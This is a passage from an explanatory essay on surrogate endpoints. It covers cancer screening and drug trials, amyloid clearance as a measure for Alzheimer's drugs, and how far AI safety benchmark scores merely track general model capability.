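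This argument holds only if the drug does no harm after progression or in ways that scans don't show. The FDA's 2025 draft describes drugs that acted against tumors but were toxic enough to worsen survival. It recommends that every randomized cancer trial check for such harm, even when survival is not the main endpoint. That seems a sensible compromise, since ruling out serious harm usually requires observing fewer deaths than proving a modest benefit. The time saved may also be smaller than supporters expect. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*, a critique of prostate cancer trials, cites an analysis that found it relatively limited.

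### Why finding cancer earlier might not save lives

Screening trials use a different surrogate, the stage of the cancer at diagnosis. More than 90 percent of women with stage I ovarian cancer, which has not spread beyond the ovaries or fallopian tubes, survive for five years. The figure is 27 percent at stage III and 13 percent at stage IV, when the cancer has reached distant organs. If screening catches tumors before they spread, fewer people should have late-stage cancer and fewer should die.

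The best way to measure this stage shift is to count late-stage cancers among everyone assigned to each group. The share of cancers found early is a worse measure because overdiagnosis raises it without reducing the number of late-stage cancers.

Even a true fall in late-stage cancer may not reduce deaths. Imagine that 100 people in an unscreened group develop late-stage cancer and 70 die of it. Screening would have caught 20 of the tumors at an early stage. If those 20 are typical and early treatment cures them, 14 fewer people die. But screening tends to find slow tumors, and if all 20 patients would have survived with later treatment, late-stage cancer falls by 20 percent and deaths don't fall. Or the 20 tumors may be aggressive ones that had already spread undetected, and diagnosing them earlier would not prevent any deaths.

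### The UK ovarian screening trial

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) enrolled 202,638 women aged 50 to 74 between 2001 and 2005. A quarter had a yearly blood test for CA125, a protein that ovarian tumors often release, followed by an ultrasound scan if the level rose. Another quarter had a yearly ultrasound, and half had no screening. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) report the results after a median follow-up of 16 years in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*.

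The blood test moved diagnoses to earlier stages. Stage I cancers were 47 percent more common than in the unscreened group, and stage IV cancers were 24.5 percent less common. The total number of cancers hardly differed, so overdiagnosis can't explain much of the shift. Yet 58 of every 10,000 women in the blood-test group died of the disease, compared with 61 in the unscreened group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Ultrasound alone didn't significantly reduce deaths either.

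Menon and colleagues concluded that screening trials should use deaths as their main outcome. The trial is strong evidence against relying on stage I or stage IV figures alone, since both improved sharply while deaths changed little. It is weaker evidence against counting stages III and IV together, because that combined figure also changed little. It fell by 10 percent, and the true change could have been anything from a 21 percent fall to a 2 percent rise.

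*Can ovarian cancer screening work?*, a later analysis of the trial's data, offers a biological explanation. It estimates that the most common and lethal type of ovarian cancer stays detectable at an early stage for less than six months. A yearly test, however accurate, would miss many such tumors at that stage. Screening for longer would have cut deaths by at most 15 percent.

### NHS-Galleri

Galleri, a blood test made by the American company GRAIL, looks for a signal shared by many types of cancer. The NHS-Galleri trial assigned about 142,000 people in England, aged 50 to 77, to standard screening with or without the test. Participants gave three blood samples about a year apart. The primary endpoint was the number of stage III and IV diagnoses across 12 types of cancer, which would produce a result years before a count of deaths could.

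The trial missed that endpoint. The rate of late-stage cancer was 3 percent higher with the test, with a plausible range from 8 percent lower to 14 percent higher, according to LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). Stage IV diagnoses alone fell by 9 percent in the first round of testing, 22 percent in the second and 26 percent in the third, or 14 percent overall. BioPharma Dive reported that GRAIL's shares lost about half their value in a day when the company announced the first results in February.

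Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, acknowledged on the NHS-Galleri website that the trial missed its primary goal but called the stage IV reduction "clinically meaningful". He described it as greater than 20 percent, which is true of the later rounds but not of the whole trial. Emphasizing the later rounds is partly justified, because the first round finds many cancers that have already spread. Moran (2026), in *ASCO 2026*, was less impressed and noted that the new data could not change the missed endpoint. The researchers had chosen stage IV as a secondary endpoint before seeing the results. But the overall stage IV result was only just statistically significant, with an upper confidence limit of 0.998, where 1 means no effect.

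If stage IV diagnoses fell while the combined total did not, stage III diagnoses must have risen. Suppose half of the late-stage cancers in the comparison group were stage IV. For every 100 late-stage cancers in that group, the tested group would have 43 at stage IV instead of 50, and 60 at stage III instead of 50. The test may have found some cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, which could help those patients. It may also have found stage III cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the trial's count ended. A longer follow-up would help separate these two effects, and *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* had questioned the three-year limit before the results came out.

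Neither stage figure shows whether the test saves lives. In UKCTOCS, stage IV diagnoses fell by about as much as in Galleri's later rounds, but deaths did not fall significantly. Ovarian cancer deaths may be unusually hard to reduce through screening, but GRAIL would need evidence that other cancers are different.

### Late-stage cancer and deaths in 41 trials

A 2024 *JAMA* study by researchers at the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, compared reductions in late-stage cancer with reductions in cancer deaths across 41 randomized screening trials. The relationship between the two depended on the type of cancer (IARC, 2024).

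| Cancer | Link between late-stage diagnoses and deaths |
|---|---|
| Lung | Close, with reductions of similar size |
| Ovary | Close, with reductions of similar size |
| Breast | Close, but deaths fell much less than late-stage diagnoses |
| Colon and rectum | Apparently weak |
| Prostate | Apparently weak |

The close link for ovarian cancer is consistent with reading UKCTOCS as a trial in which neither measure changed much. Given the differences between cancers in the table, if a test covers many cancers at once, the same total reduction in late-stage diagnoses could save many lives if it came mostly from lung cancer but few if it came mostly from prostate cancer. Hilary Robbins, one of the researchers, warned in an IARC press release that even a successful result in the English trial would not make it certain that the test saved lives.

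GRAIL published its own analysis, *Strong association between reduction of late-stage cancers and reduction of cancer-specific mortality* (2024), seven weeks later. The two findings are compatible, because a relationship can be strong across all cancers together and still fail for some of them. But a patient or a health service needs to know whether it holds for the particular cancers a test finds.

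### AI-supported mammography in Sweden

A Swedish trial of breast screening used another kind of surrogate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reading the X-rays of about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is standard. In the other, AI software assigned each X-ray to one or two radiologists and helped them spot tumors.

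Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally common. The remaining cancers were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a 12 percent reduction that was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was no worse than standard reading, and it did.

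The interval cancer rate is closer to the outcome than the detection rate, because every interval cancer is one that screening failed to catch, while overdiagnosis alone can raise the detection rate. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding only those 11 extra cancers would have raised the detection rate to about 77 percent, so more than half of the improvement came from the other 65 or so.

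The trial's results cover diagnoses, not deaths, so Live Science's *A second set of eyes* overstated them by describing the trial as the first to show that AI improves outcomes for breast cancer patients. In the breast cancer trials that IARC reviewed, deaths fell much less than late-stage cancers did, and a fall in interval cancers might likewise lead to a smaller fall in deaths.

The next rounds of screening should help to explain the 65 or so extra cancers. If AI found them early, radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women next time. If the number doesn't drop, many of the extra cancers may be overdiagnosed. Kristina Lång, who led the research, said in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that studies of those rounds are still needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

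## Dementia: clearing amyloid and slowing decline

Dementia researchers have no outcome as easy to count as deaths, which cancer researchers can wait for when they doubt a surrogate. People with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, lose memory and independence over many years, and doctors judge its progress from interviews and tests whose results vary from visit to visit. Brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the disease, give more consistent results. In 2021 the FDA accepted a reduction in amyloid as grounds for accelerated approval, the route it already used for many cancer drugs. Researchers still disagree about how much clearing amyloid helps patients.

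### The amyloid hypothesis

In Alzheimer's disease, fragments of amyloid beta clump into plaques between nerve cells, and a second protein, tau, forms tangles inside the cells. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the plaques form first and trigger the tangles, and the cells then die. The best evidence for this is genetic. People who inherit rare mutations that affect amyloid production accumulate amyloid and usually develop the disease young.

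However, amyloid builds up over decades and levels off years before serious symptoms appear, as Chen, Hutchison and colleagues explain in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Changes in amyloid therefore shouldn't predict which untreated patients in a trial decline fastest. Tau tangles follow symptoms more closely. Unlike amyloid, extra heartbeats and CD4 counts predicted patients' futures well but the effects of treatment badly.

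Positron emission tomography (PET) measures amyloid plaques in living people. Doctors inject a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to plaques, then compare the signal from the outer brain with that from a reference region. The ratio of the two signals, called the SUVR, depends on the tracer, so researchers often convert it to the Centiloid scale, where 0 is the average for people without amyloid buildup and 100 is the average for people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. The scan doesn't detect small, soluble clumps of amyloid, which may also be toxic.

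### Half a point out of 18

Most of the recent trials measure decline on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows them well, then scores memory, orientation, judgment, community life, home life and personal care from 0 to 3 each. The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score means greater impairment. In the main trials of the newer drugs, people with early disease who took a placebo worsened by roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points in 18 months.

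The approved drugs reduce that worsening by about half a point, and it isn't clear that anyone would notice. Andrews and colleagues estimated in 2019 that doctors see a meaningful decline when a patient worsens by about 1 point in the mildest stage, or 1.6 points in mild dementia. The drugs' effect is smaller than both figures. But those figures describe changes in one person, while a trial reports the difference between two averages. A drug that spared a quarter of patients a 2-point decline and did nothing for the rest would have an average effect of 0.5 points. The average would be the same if every patient declined half a point less, and possibly none of them would notice.

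### Drugs that barely touched the plaques

The first antibodies against amyloid, including bapineuzumab, solanezumab and crenezumab, did not slow decline. They removed very little plaque at the doses tested, so their failure is weak evidence about the effects of clearing plaque.

Verubecestat instead blocked BACE, an enzyme that helps make amyloid. It cut amyloid in the spinal fluid by more than 60 percent but shrank existing plaques only slightly. In a trial of people with very early disease, those on the higher dose worsened by 2.0 CDR-SB points in two years, compared with 1.6 on placebo. Using spinal-fluid amyloid as the surrogate would have led researchers to predict, wrongly, that the drug would work.

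Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that treats verubecestat and two similar failures as useful negative controls, because the plaques hardly changed and patients didn't benefit. The small change in plaques explains the lack of benefit but not the harm. Verubecestat blocks BACE, an enzyme that also acts on other proteins nerve cells use, so the drug could plausibly have harmed patients through a route that doesn't involve amyloid.

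### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, an antibody made by the American company Biogen, was one of the first drugs to clear large amounts of plaque. Biogen tested it in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in 2019 when an interim analysis predicted failure. When more data were included, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 0.39 points, or 22 percent, less than those on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo. The low dose in ENGAGE removed less amyloid than the high dose, but patients on it declined 0.18 points less than those on placebo, a difference that chance could explain.

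Biogen later attributed the ENGAGE result to a few patients who declined extremely fast and to lower exposure to the full dose. Both explanations are possible, but the company looked for them only after seeing an unexpected result.

The FDA's outside advisers rejected the evidence for full approval of Aduhelm in November 2020. On June 7, 2021, the agency instead granted the drug accelerated approval because it removed plaque. Alzforum's *Lecanemab Follows Aduhelm's Path to Accelerated Approval* reports that the FDA had not consulted the advisers about the change, and that one of them, Aaron Kesselheim, resigned in protest. Eric Siemers, a former Eli Lilly researcher, suggested in a comment on the article that new results for another antibody, donanemab, had persuaded the agency that plaque removal was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

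Evidence from related drugs can help validate a surrogate. This reasoning was weak for aducanumab because two large trials of the drug had already measured decline directly, and their results conflicted. The FDA gave Biogen nine years to complete a confirmatory trial, but the company abandoned both the trial and the drug in 2024.

### Lecanemab, gantenerumab and donanemab

Three more antibodies cleared plaque in large trials. The table compares them with high-dose aducanumab, using amyloid figures from *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs* by Ren, Singh and colleagues. All effects are differences from placebo, and 0.1 SUVR is very roughly 15 to 20 Centiloids.

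| Drug and trial | Weeks | Effect on amyloid (SUVR) | Effect on CDR-SB (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 78 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | 78 | −0.23 | +0.03 |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 116 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 116 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
| Lecanemab, CLARITY AD | 78 | −0.39 | −0.45 |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 76 | −0.51 | −0.70 |

Lecanemab, developed by Eisai and Biogen, lowered amyloid by 59 Centiloids relative to placebo and slowed decline by 27 percent. Gantenerumab removed about as much amyloid, but its effect on decline was smaller, and neither of its two trials found a statistically significant effect on its own. Chen and colleagues note that the combined result was significant and regard it as support for amyloid as a surrogate. The margins of error are wide enough that the two drugs could be equally effective. Gantenerumab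 also cleared plaque slowly, which may have left less time for a benefit to appear. Even so, no one could use the results in the table to predict a new drug's effect with much precision.

Donanemab, made by Eli Lilly, removed 87 Centiloids of amyloid. On an 18-point scale, patients on the drug worsened by 1.72 points over 76 weeks, compared with 2.42 on placebo, so their decline was 28.9 percent slower. If decline is steady, patients on placebo had worsened by 1.72 points after about 54 weeks, so the drug delayed decline by five months. The five-month delay sounds more impressive than the 0.7-point difference, but both describe the same result.

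These patients started with about 103 Centiloids of amyloid on average, so donanemab left little to remove. If the benefit is proportional to the amyloid cleared, removing all of it would have reduced decline by about 0.8 points over the same period. Amyloid could therefore be a good surrogate even if the drugs that clear it have modest effects.

The benefit may grow with time. *Donanemab in early symptomatic Alzheimer's disease* (2026) reports increasing benefits over three years. But by then the trial no longer had a placebo group, so the researchers compared patients with people from a separate long-term study, after weighting the two groups to make them more alike. This comparison is weaker evidence than the placebo-controlled results from the first 76 weeks.

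### Harms that amyloid scans don't measure

The antibodies can make the brain swell or bleed. A Cochrane review of 11 trials, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, found brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. Most people with swelling had no obvious symptoms, but the trials reported symptoms inconsistently. The review found no overall increase in deaths. In the donanemab trial, however, 24 percent of treated patients had swelling, and investigators linked three deaths to the drug.

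A patient with dangerous swelling would count as a success on an amyloid scan if the plaques had gone. CDR-SB should capture lasting damage to thinking or daily life, but swelling can bias the score. Patients and their families can tell from the swelling that the patient is on the real drug, and their hopes may influence the interviews that determine the score. The size of this bias is unknown, but it would make the drugs that cause the most swelling look better than they are.

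### The case for amyloid as a surrogate

A 2026 review by Chen and colleagues in the *Journal of Prevention of Alzheimer's Disease* makes the fullest case for amyloid. Biogen funded it, and nine of its 14 authors worked for the company at the time. Another author, Paul Aisen, chairs the steering committee of the aducanumab program. These ties are a reason to check the authors' choices carefully, though much of the argument rests on published trial results.

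Their main evidence is a trial-level comparison of the newer antibodies. Treatment groups with larger reductions in amyloid tended to have larger benefits on CDR-SB, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Leaving out the high-dose ENGAGE group raised the correlation to 0.84. Both figures would count as medium by the convention Prasad's team used for cancer surrogates. When the researchers randomly re-paired the amyloid and clinical results, a correlation above 0.7 appeared about 0.05 percent of the time.

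That makes coincidence unlikely, but it doesn't rule out other differences between the drugs as an explanation. Chen and colleagues accept that a trial-level correlation is necessary but not sufficient for a surrogate. They also accept that amyloid has not yet been fully validated, and that more research is needed before it is used in people without symptoms.

*Lower Amyloid Levels after Donanemab Treatment Correlated with Slower Clinical Decline* (Practical Neurology, 2025) describes an analysis of 1,582 participants in the donanemab trial, sorted into ten groups by their lowest amyloid level after treatment began. Groups with less remaining amyloid declined more slowly, with an R² of 0.87 for CDR-SB.

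The analysis also covered blood markers, including p-tau217, a form of tau that rises as plaques accumulate. P-tau217 fell as amyloid fell, with an R² of 0.86. For neurofilament light chain, which damaged nerve fibers release, R² was only 0.03. The p-tau217 result adds less support than it seems to, because that marker follows plaques so closely. A matching fall in neurofilament would have been better evidence that clearing plaques protects nerve cells.

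### Why ten groups from one trial can't settle the question

The published R² of 0.87 is compatible with a very weak relationship between remaining amyloid and decline among individual patients, because it describes ten group averages. If remaining amyloid explained only 4 percent of the variation in decline among 1,582 people, researchers who sorted them by amyloid level into ten groups of about 158 and compared the averages should still expect an R² of about 0.86. Averaging cancels most of the chance differences within each group, while the small differences linked to amyloid remain.

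Patients were also not randomly assigned to these groups. Those with little amyloid left may have started with less, had milder disease or tolerated more doses. In a similar comparison for gantenerumab, patients whose amyloid fell below the threshold tended to be older, lighter and at an earlier stage of disease, and the researchers warned that these differences might explain their slower decline.

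Mixing treated and untreated patients creates another problem. People on placebo keep their amyloid, so they tend to fill the high-amyloid groups. Any drug that clears plaques and slows decline will then produce a correlation between amyloid levels and decline, even if it slows decline through a different mechanism.

Finally, the trial compared one drug with placebo, so it provides only one pair of effects, and estimating trial-level R² requires many. Even a perfect match among patients wouldn't replace the missing pairs, as the four invented trials showed earlier.

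### The case against

Ackley and colleagues combined 14 trials of amyloid-lowering drugs in the *BMJ* in 2021. They used random assignment to estimate what amyloid itself does:

effect of amyloid on cognition = drug's effect on cognition ÷ drug's effect on amyloid

Researchers found that lowering amyloid by 0.1 SUVR improved scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test, by 0.03 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. At that rate, the amount of amyloid that donanemab removes would raise scores by about 0.15 points. The calculation assumes that a drug affects cognition only through amyloid. If swelling or another side effect also impairs thinking, the calculation will underestimate the benefit of clearing plaque.

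Most of those trials tested drugs that removed little amyloid. Chen and colleagues report that Pang and colleagues later corrected inconsistencies in the data, added newer trials and found a significant benefit. According to Ren and colleagues, a 2024 update by Ackley's group also linked amyloid reduction to better CDR-SB results. The 2021 estimate is therefore no longer good evidence that clearing amyloid has no effect.

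Vincent Planche and Nicolas Villain raised a different objection in 2021, which Villain summarized in a comment on the Alzforum article. They applied Prentice's criteria and argued that only the drugs' effect on amyloid was beyond dispute, and that nobody had shown that the clinical benefit came from removing amyloid.

The lecanemab and donanemab trials have since met another of their conditions by showing a clinical effect. No one has yet proved that the drugs produce this effect by clearing amyloid. The donanemab analysis does not prove it, because patients' amyloid levels after treatment depend on more than random assignment.

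Ren and colleagues ran the broadest trial-level analysis, covering 39 placebo comparisons from 23 trials of seven antibodies. The UK's Medical Research Council funded it, although one author works for Roche, which developed gantenerumab. The researchers fitted a line relating each drug's early effect on amyloid to its later effect on CDR-SB. For a perfect surrogate, the line would pass through zero, so that no change in amyloid meant no benefit. The line would also have a nonzero slope, and every trial would fall exactly on it.

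The line came close to this, passing near zero with little remaining scatter between trials. Each 0.1 SUVR of amyloid removed went with about 0.14 points less decline. This confirms the overall association Chen and colleagues found. But the relationship was weak for ADAS-Cog, another common scale of memory and thinking, and absent for the MMSE. The MMSE result is less worrying than it looks, because the scale is not very sensitive and fewer trials reported it.

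The results for single drugs matter more. Estimates from the trials of any one antibody were too uncertain to establish the relationship. When the researchers also used data from the other drugs to inform each drug's estimate, they found a moderate relationship only for aducanumab and lecanemab. Bapineuzumab showed none despite a similar amount of data, but it hardly changes amyloid, so its trials provide little evidence about the effect of changing it.

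The strong overall relationship therefore comes partly from comparing drugs that clear plaque with drugs that don't. Those drugs also differ in how often they cause brain swelling and in how researchers selected the patients. Amyloid removal probably predicts fairly well whether another plaque-clearing antibody will have some effect on CDR-SB. The evidence that it predicts the size of that effect, or the effect of other kinds of drugs, is much weaker.

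### Semaglutide and the other biomarkers

Trials of semaglutide, a diabetes and obesity drug, tested markers other than amyloid scans. In observational studies, people taking drugs of this type had developed dementia less often, so its maker, Novo Nordisk, ran two placebo-controlled trials, evoke and evoke+, in about 3,800 people with early Alzheimer's disease. It announced in late 2025 that both had failed. *GLP-1 receptor agonists as potential disease-modifying agents in Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease* reports that after two years the differences from placebo in CDR-SB were −0.08 and +0.10 points, neither significant.

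Several spinal fluid markers nevertheless improved. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's* lists p-tau217, total tau, a marker of inflammation, and neurogranin, which is linked to nerve-cell damage. In *New data from semaglutide trials provides critical insights to guide next generation*, the Alzheimer's Drug Discovery Foundation, a charity that funded early research behind the trials, says the reductions were up to 10 percent and too small to affect patients.

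The changes in the markers may indeed have been too small, just as a gain of 30 CD4 cells may have been too small to help people with HIV. Very little semaglutide reaches the brain, so the trials were a weak test of whether large changes in the markers would help. They were a good test of the looser claim that a statistically significant improvement in several markers at once is a promising sign, and in these trials the markers improved but decline did not slow.

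This matters for the FDA's draft guidance on early Alzheimer's disease, which the agency revised in March 2024. *FDA updates early Alzheimer's drug development guidance to add support for biomarkers* (Craven, 2024) describes the guidance's new section on surrogate endpoints. For people who have biological signs of the disease but no symptoms, the FDA says a consistent effect across several biomarkers would be more persuasive than an effect on one. It still wants trials to measure clinical outcomes.

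Several markers that all respond to the same process provide less evidence than markers of separate processes would. A drug that clears plaque will usually also lower p-tau217, whether or not it preserves memory. In August 2026 the FDA cleared its fourth Alzheimer's blood test, which measures p-tau217 (Alzheimer's Association, 2026), but a test can be good at diagnosing the disease and still be a poor measure of whether a treatment works.

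The FDA based its full approval of lecanemab in July 2023 on the drug's effect on decline and did not declare amyloid a validated surrogate, as Citeline reported in *After Leqembi Approval, US FDA In No Rush To Declare Amyloid*. Lecanemab had received accelerated approval six months earlier.

### New evidence in 2026

Cochrane's review, published in April 2026, covered 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It concluded that the antibodies' average effect on cognition and dementia severity after 18 months was trivial. Cochrane's *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer's drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* quotes co-author Edo Richard as saying there was no correlation between removing amyloid and clinical benefit.

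Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026) reports the objection that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. An average that includes solanezumab, which removed hardly any plaque, is a poor estimate of donanemab's effect. A single average also can't show whether drugs that remove more amyloid work better. Ren's analysis tested this directly and found that they do on CDR-SB.

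The critics have a weaker case on the size of the benefit. Even the best result, donanemab's 0.70 points, is below the 1-point threshold, so leaving out the failed drugs wouldn't change Cochrane's conclusion for anyone who accepts that threshold. But people who think a five-month delay is worth having can reasonably reject the threshold.

Diranersen, a drug that reduces tau production, produced more hopeful but less reliable results in November. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that patients on one dose declined 38 percent less over 96 weeks than those who had started on placebo. The 1.09-point difference would be larger than for any antibody in the table. The drug also lowered tau in the spinal fluid and on brain scans.

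But the trial missed its primary endpoint and, contrary to expectation, higher doses did not work better than lower ones. By 96 weeks everyone knew they could be receiving the drug, and some of the original placebo group had received a dose. Reporting the best of several doses also selects partly for luck, as may have happened in bevacizumab's first breast cancer trial. A larger trial is needed to show whether lowering tau is a better surrogate than clearing amyloid.

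### Did the surrogate narrow the search?

Amyloid scans gave companies a faster way to test antibodies that clear plaque. The scans can show an effect within months, and since 2021 that effect has offered a possible route to approval. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that drugs aimed at tau, inflammation or soluble amyloid might help patients while barely changing the scan. Those drugs can't use the same route, so companies have a reason to prefer plaque removal even if other approaches are equally promising. The Cochrane review now calls for research to concentrate on other mechanisms.

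The focus on amyloid is older than the surrogate, though. Scientists proposed the amyloid hypothesis in the early 1990s, more than a decade before PET scans could show plaques in living patients. The journalist Sharon Begley reported for STAT in 2019 that researchers with other theories had struggled for years to win grants and publish their work. That was two years before the FDA accepted amyloid removal as a basis for approval, so the hypothesis, which had strong genetic support, probably influenced the field's direction more than the surrogate did.

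Without the scans, researchers also couldn't have told whether the early antibodies failed because clearing plaque was useless or because the drugs hadn't cleared it. Companies have also paid for large trials of drugs based on other ideas, including semaglutide and diranersen. These trials don't show how much money would have gone elsewhere without the surrogate, but they count against the claim that the focus on amyloid shut out every alternative.

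Supporters of the hypothesis argue that treatment has come too late, after plaques have set off the damage. Eli Lilly is testing donanemab in about 3,000 people who have signs of the disease but no symptoms. The registry entry for *A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)* lists November 2027 as the date for the main results. If the drug clears participants' plaques and they still decline as fast as people on placebo, the argument that treatment came too late will be much harder to defend.

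## AI safety benchmarks: what a rising score shows

Drug researchers who doubt a marker can run a trial and see how patients fare, but AI alignment researchers rarely get such a clear answer. They want an AI system's goals to agree with human values even in rare situations where a mistake would be disastrous, and nobody can observe all of those situations before release. Developers therefore report scores on benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes a widely cited definition of a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which together represent a task or ability. Many safety benchmarks are fixed lists of written questions for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, with a rule for grading its answers.

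### Safety scores that rise with capability

A larger model with a higher safety score may be safer, but the benchmark may also reward general knowledge and reasoning, which larger models tend to have more of. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores follow general capability across 26 chat models.

They first made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the columns on the same scale, they looked for the weighted sum of the columns that varied most between models, which statisticians call the first principal component:

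capability score = *w*₁ × (score on test 1) + … + *w*₁₂ × (score on test 12)

This number captured 70.8 percent of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, counting higher scores as safer. For each benchmark, they calculated the correlation between its ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are in the same order, and −100 percent means they are in reverse order.

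| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversational answers that an AI grader rates highly | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
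| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests worded to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

A typical capability test would have a correlation of about 84 percent with the combined score (the square root of 0.708). MT-Bench comes close to that, and Chatbot Arena falls well short. MT-Bench's correlation with the combined score is also higher than the capability tests' average correlation with each other, which is 67.5 percent, but that comparison slightly favors MT-Bench because a combined score is less noisy than a single test.

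Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety. They concluded that about half of the benchmarks they studied could be used for this. Google DeepMind, for example, had reported results on part of a bias benchmark called BBQ as evidence of safety. Each question in that part comes with a passage that contains the answer, and scores had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. BBQ's designers had included these questions only for comparison with ambiguous ones. Safetywashing doesn't require dishonesty, because people tend to assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. A rising benchmark score, like a rising cancer survival rate, can be accurate even when the usual explanation for it is wrong.

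Sometimes the choice of formula determines whether a benchmark tracks capability. A well-calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and result, where lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − confidence)² + average of *p* × (1 − *p*)

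Here *p* is the share of answers that are right at a given confidence level. Only the first part measures calibration. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is always certain and right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it scores better, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based on the first part alone.

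### Why the correlation doesn't settle the matter

A safety property can be real even if it improves with capability. If cars with more powerful engines also tend to have better brakes, engine power predicts stopping distance, but the better brakes still prevent crashes. Likewise, a model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whether or not anyone set out to make it truthful.

The correlation could also have a common cause, since companies that can afford the largest models can probably afford the most safety training. Data from 26 models can't distinguish between these explanations. Ren's team argues more convincingly that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that won't shrink as models improve. That is sensible if the trend continues, but past models provide little evidence about dangers that appear only in more capable ones.

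Ren and colleagues also accept that a low correlation with capability doesn't prove a benchmark is good. A benchmark that assigned scores by coin flip would have a correlation near zero. A strongly negative correlation still ties scores to capability. WMDP scores fall as capability rises, almost as consistently as QuALITY scores rise with it. A developer could raise a model's WMDP score by removing dangerous knowledge, as the designers intended, or by making the model worse at everything.

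### Names and contents

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers often couldn't tell whether a small lead was due to chance. Reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. Only about 8 percent of the benchmarks concerned alignment.

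In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used the scores to check whether the benchmarks measure what they are meant to. They adapted a method that Donald Campbell, known for Campbell's law, published with Donald Fiske in 1959. In a valid set of tests, those of the same property should agree with each other more than with tests of other properties.

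Safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Two benchmarks for bias, or two for refusing harmful requests, often ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. A company could look good or bad on "bias" depending on which benchmark it chose. Desai's team doesn't blame the disagreement entirely on the benchmarks, since bias may be several different things that don't necessarily correlate.

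The bias benchmark BBQ can measure reasoning ability instead of bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased or may just reason badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model.

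Benchmarks that used an AI model to grade free-form answers tended to give similar results, even when they were supposed to measure different things. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

### One refusal score or several

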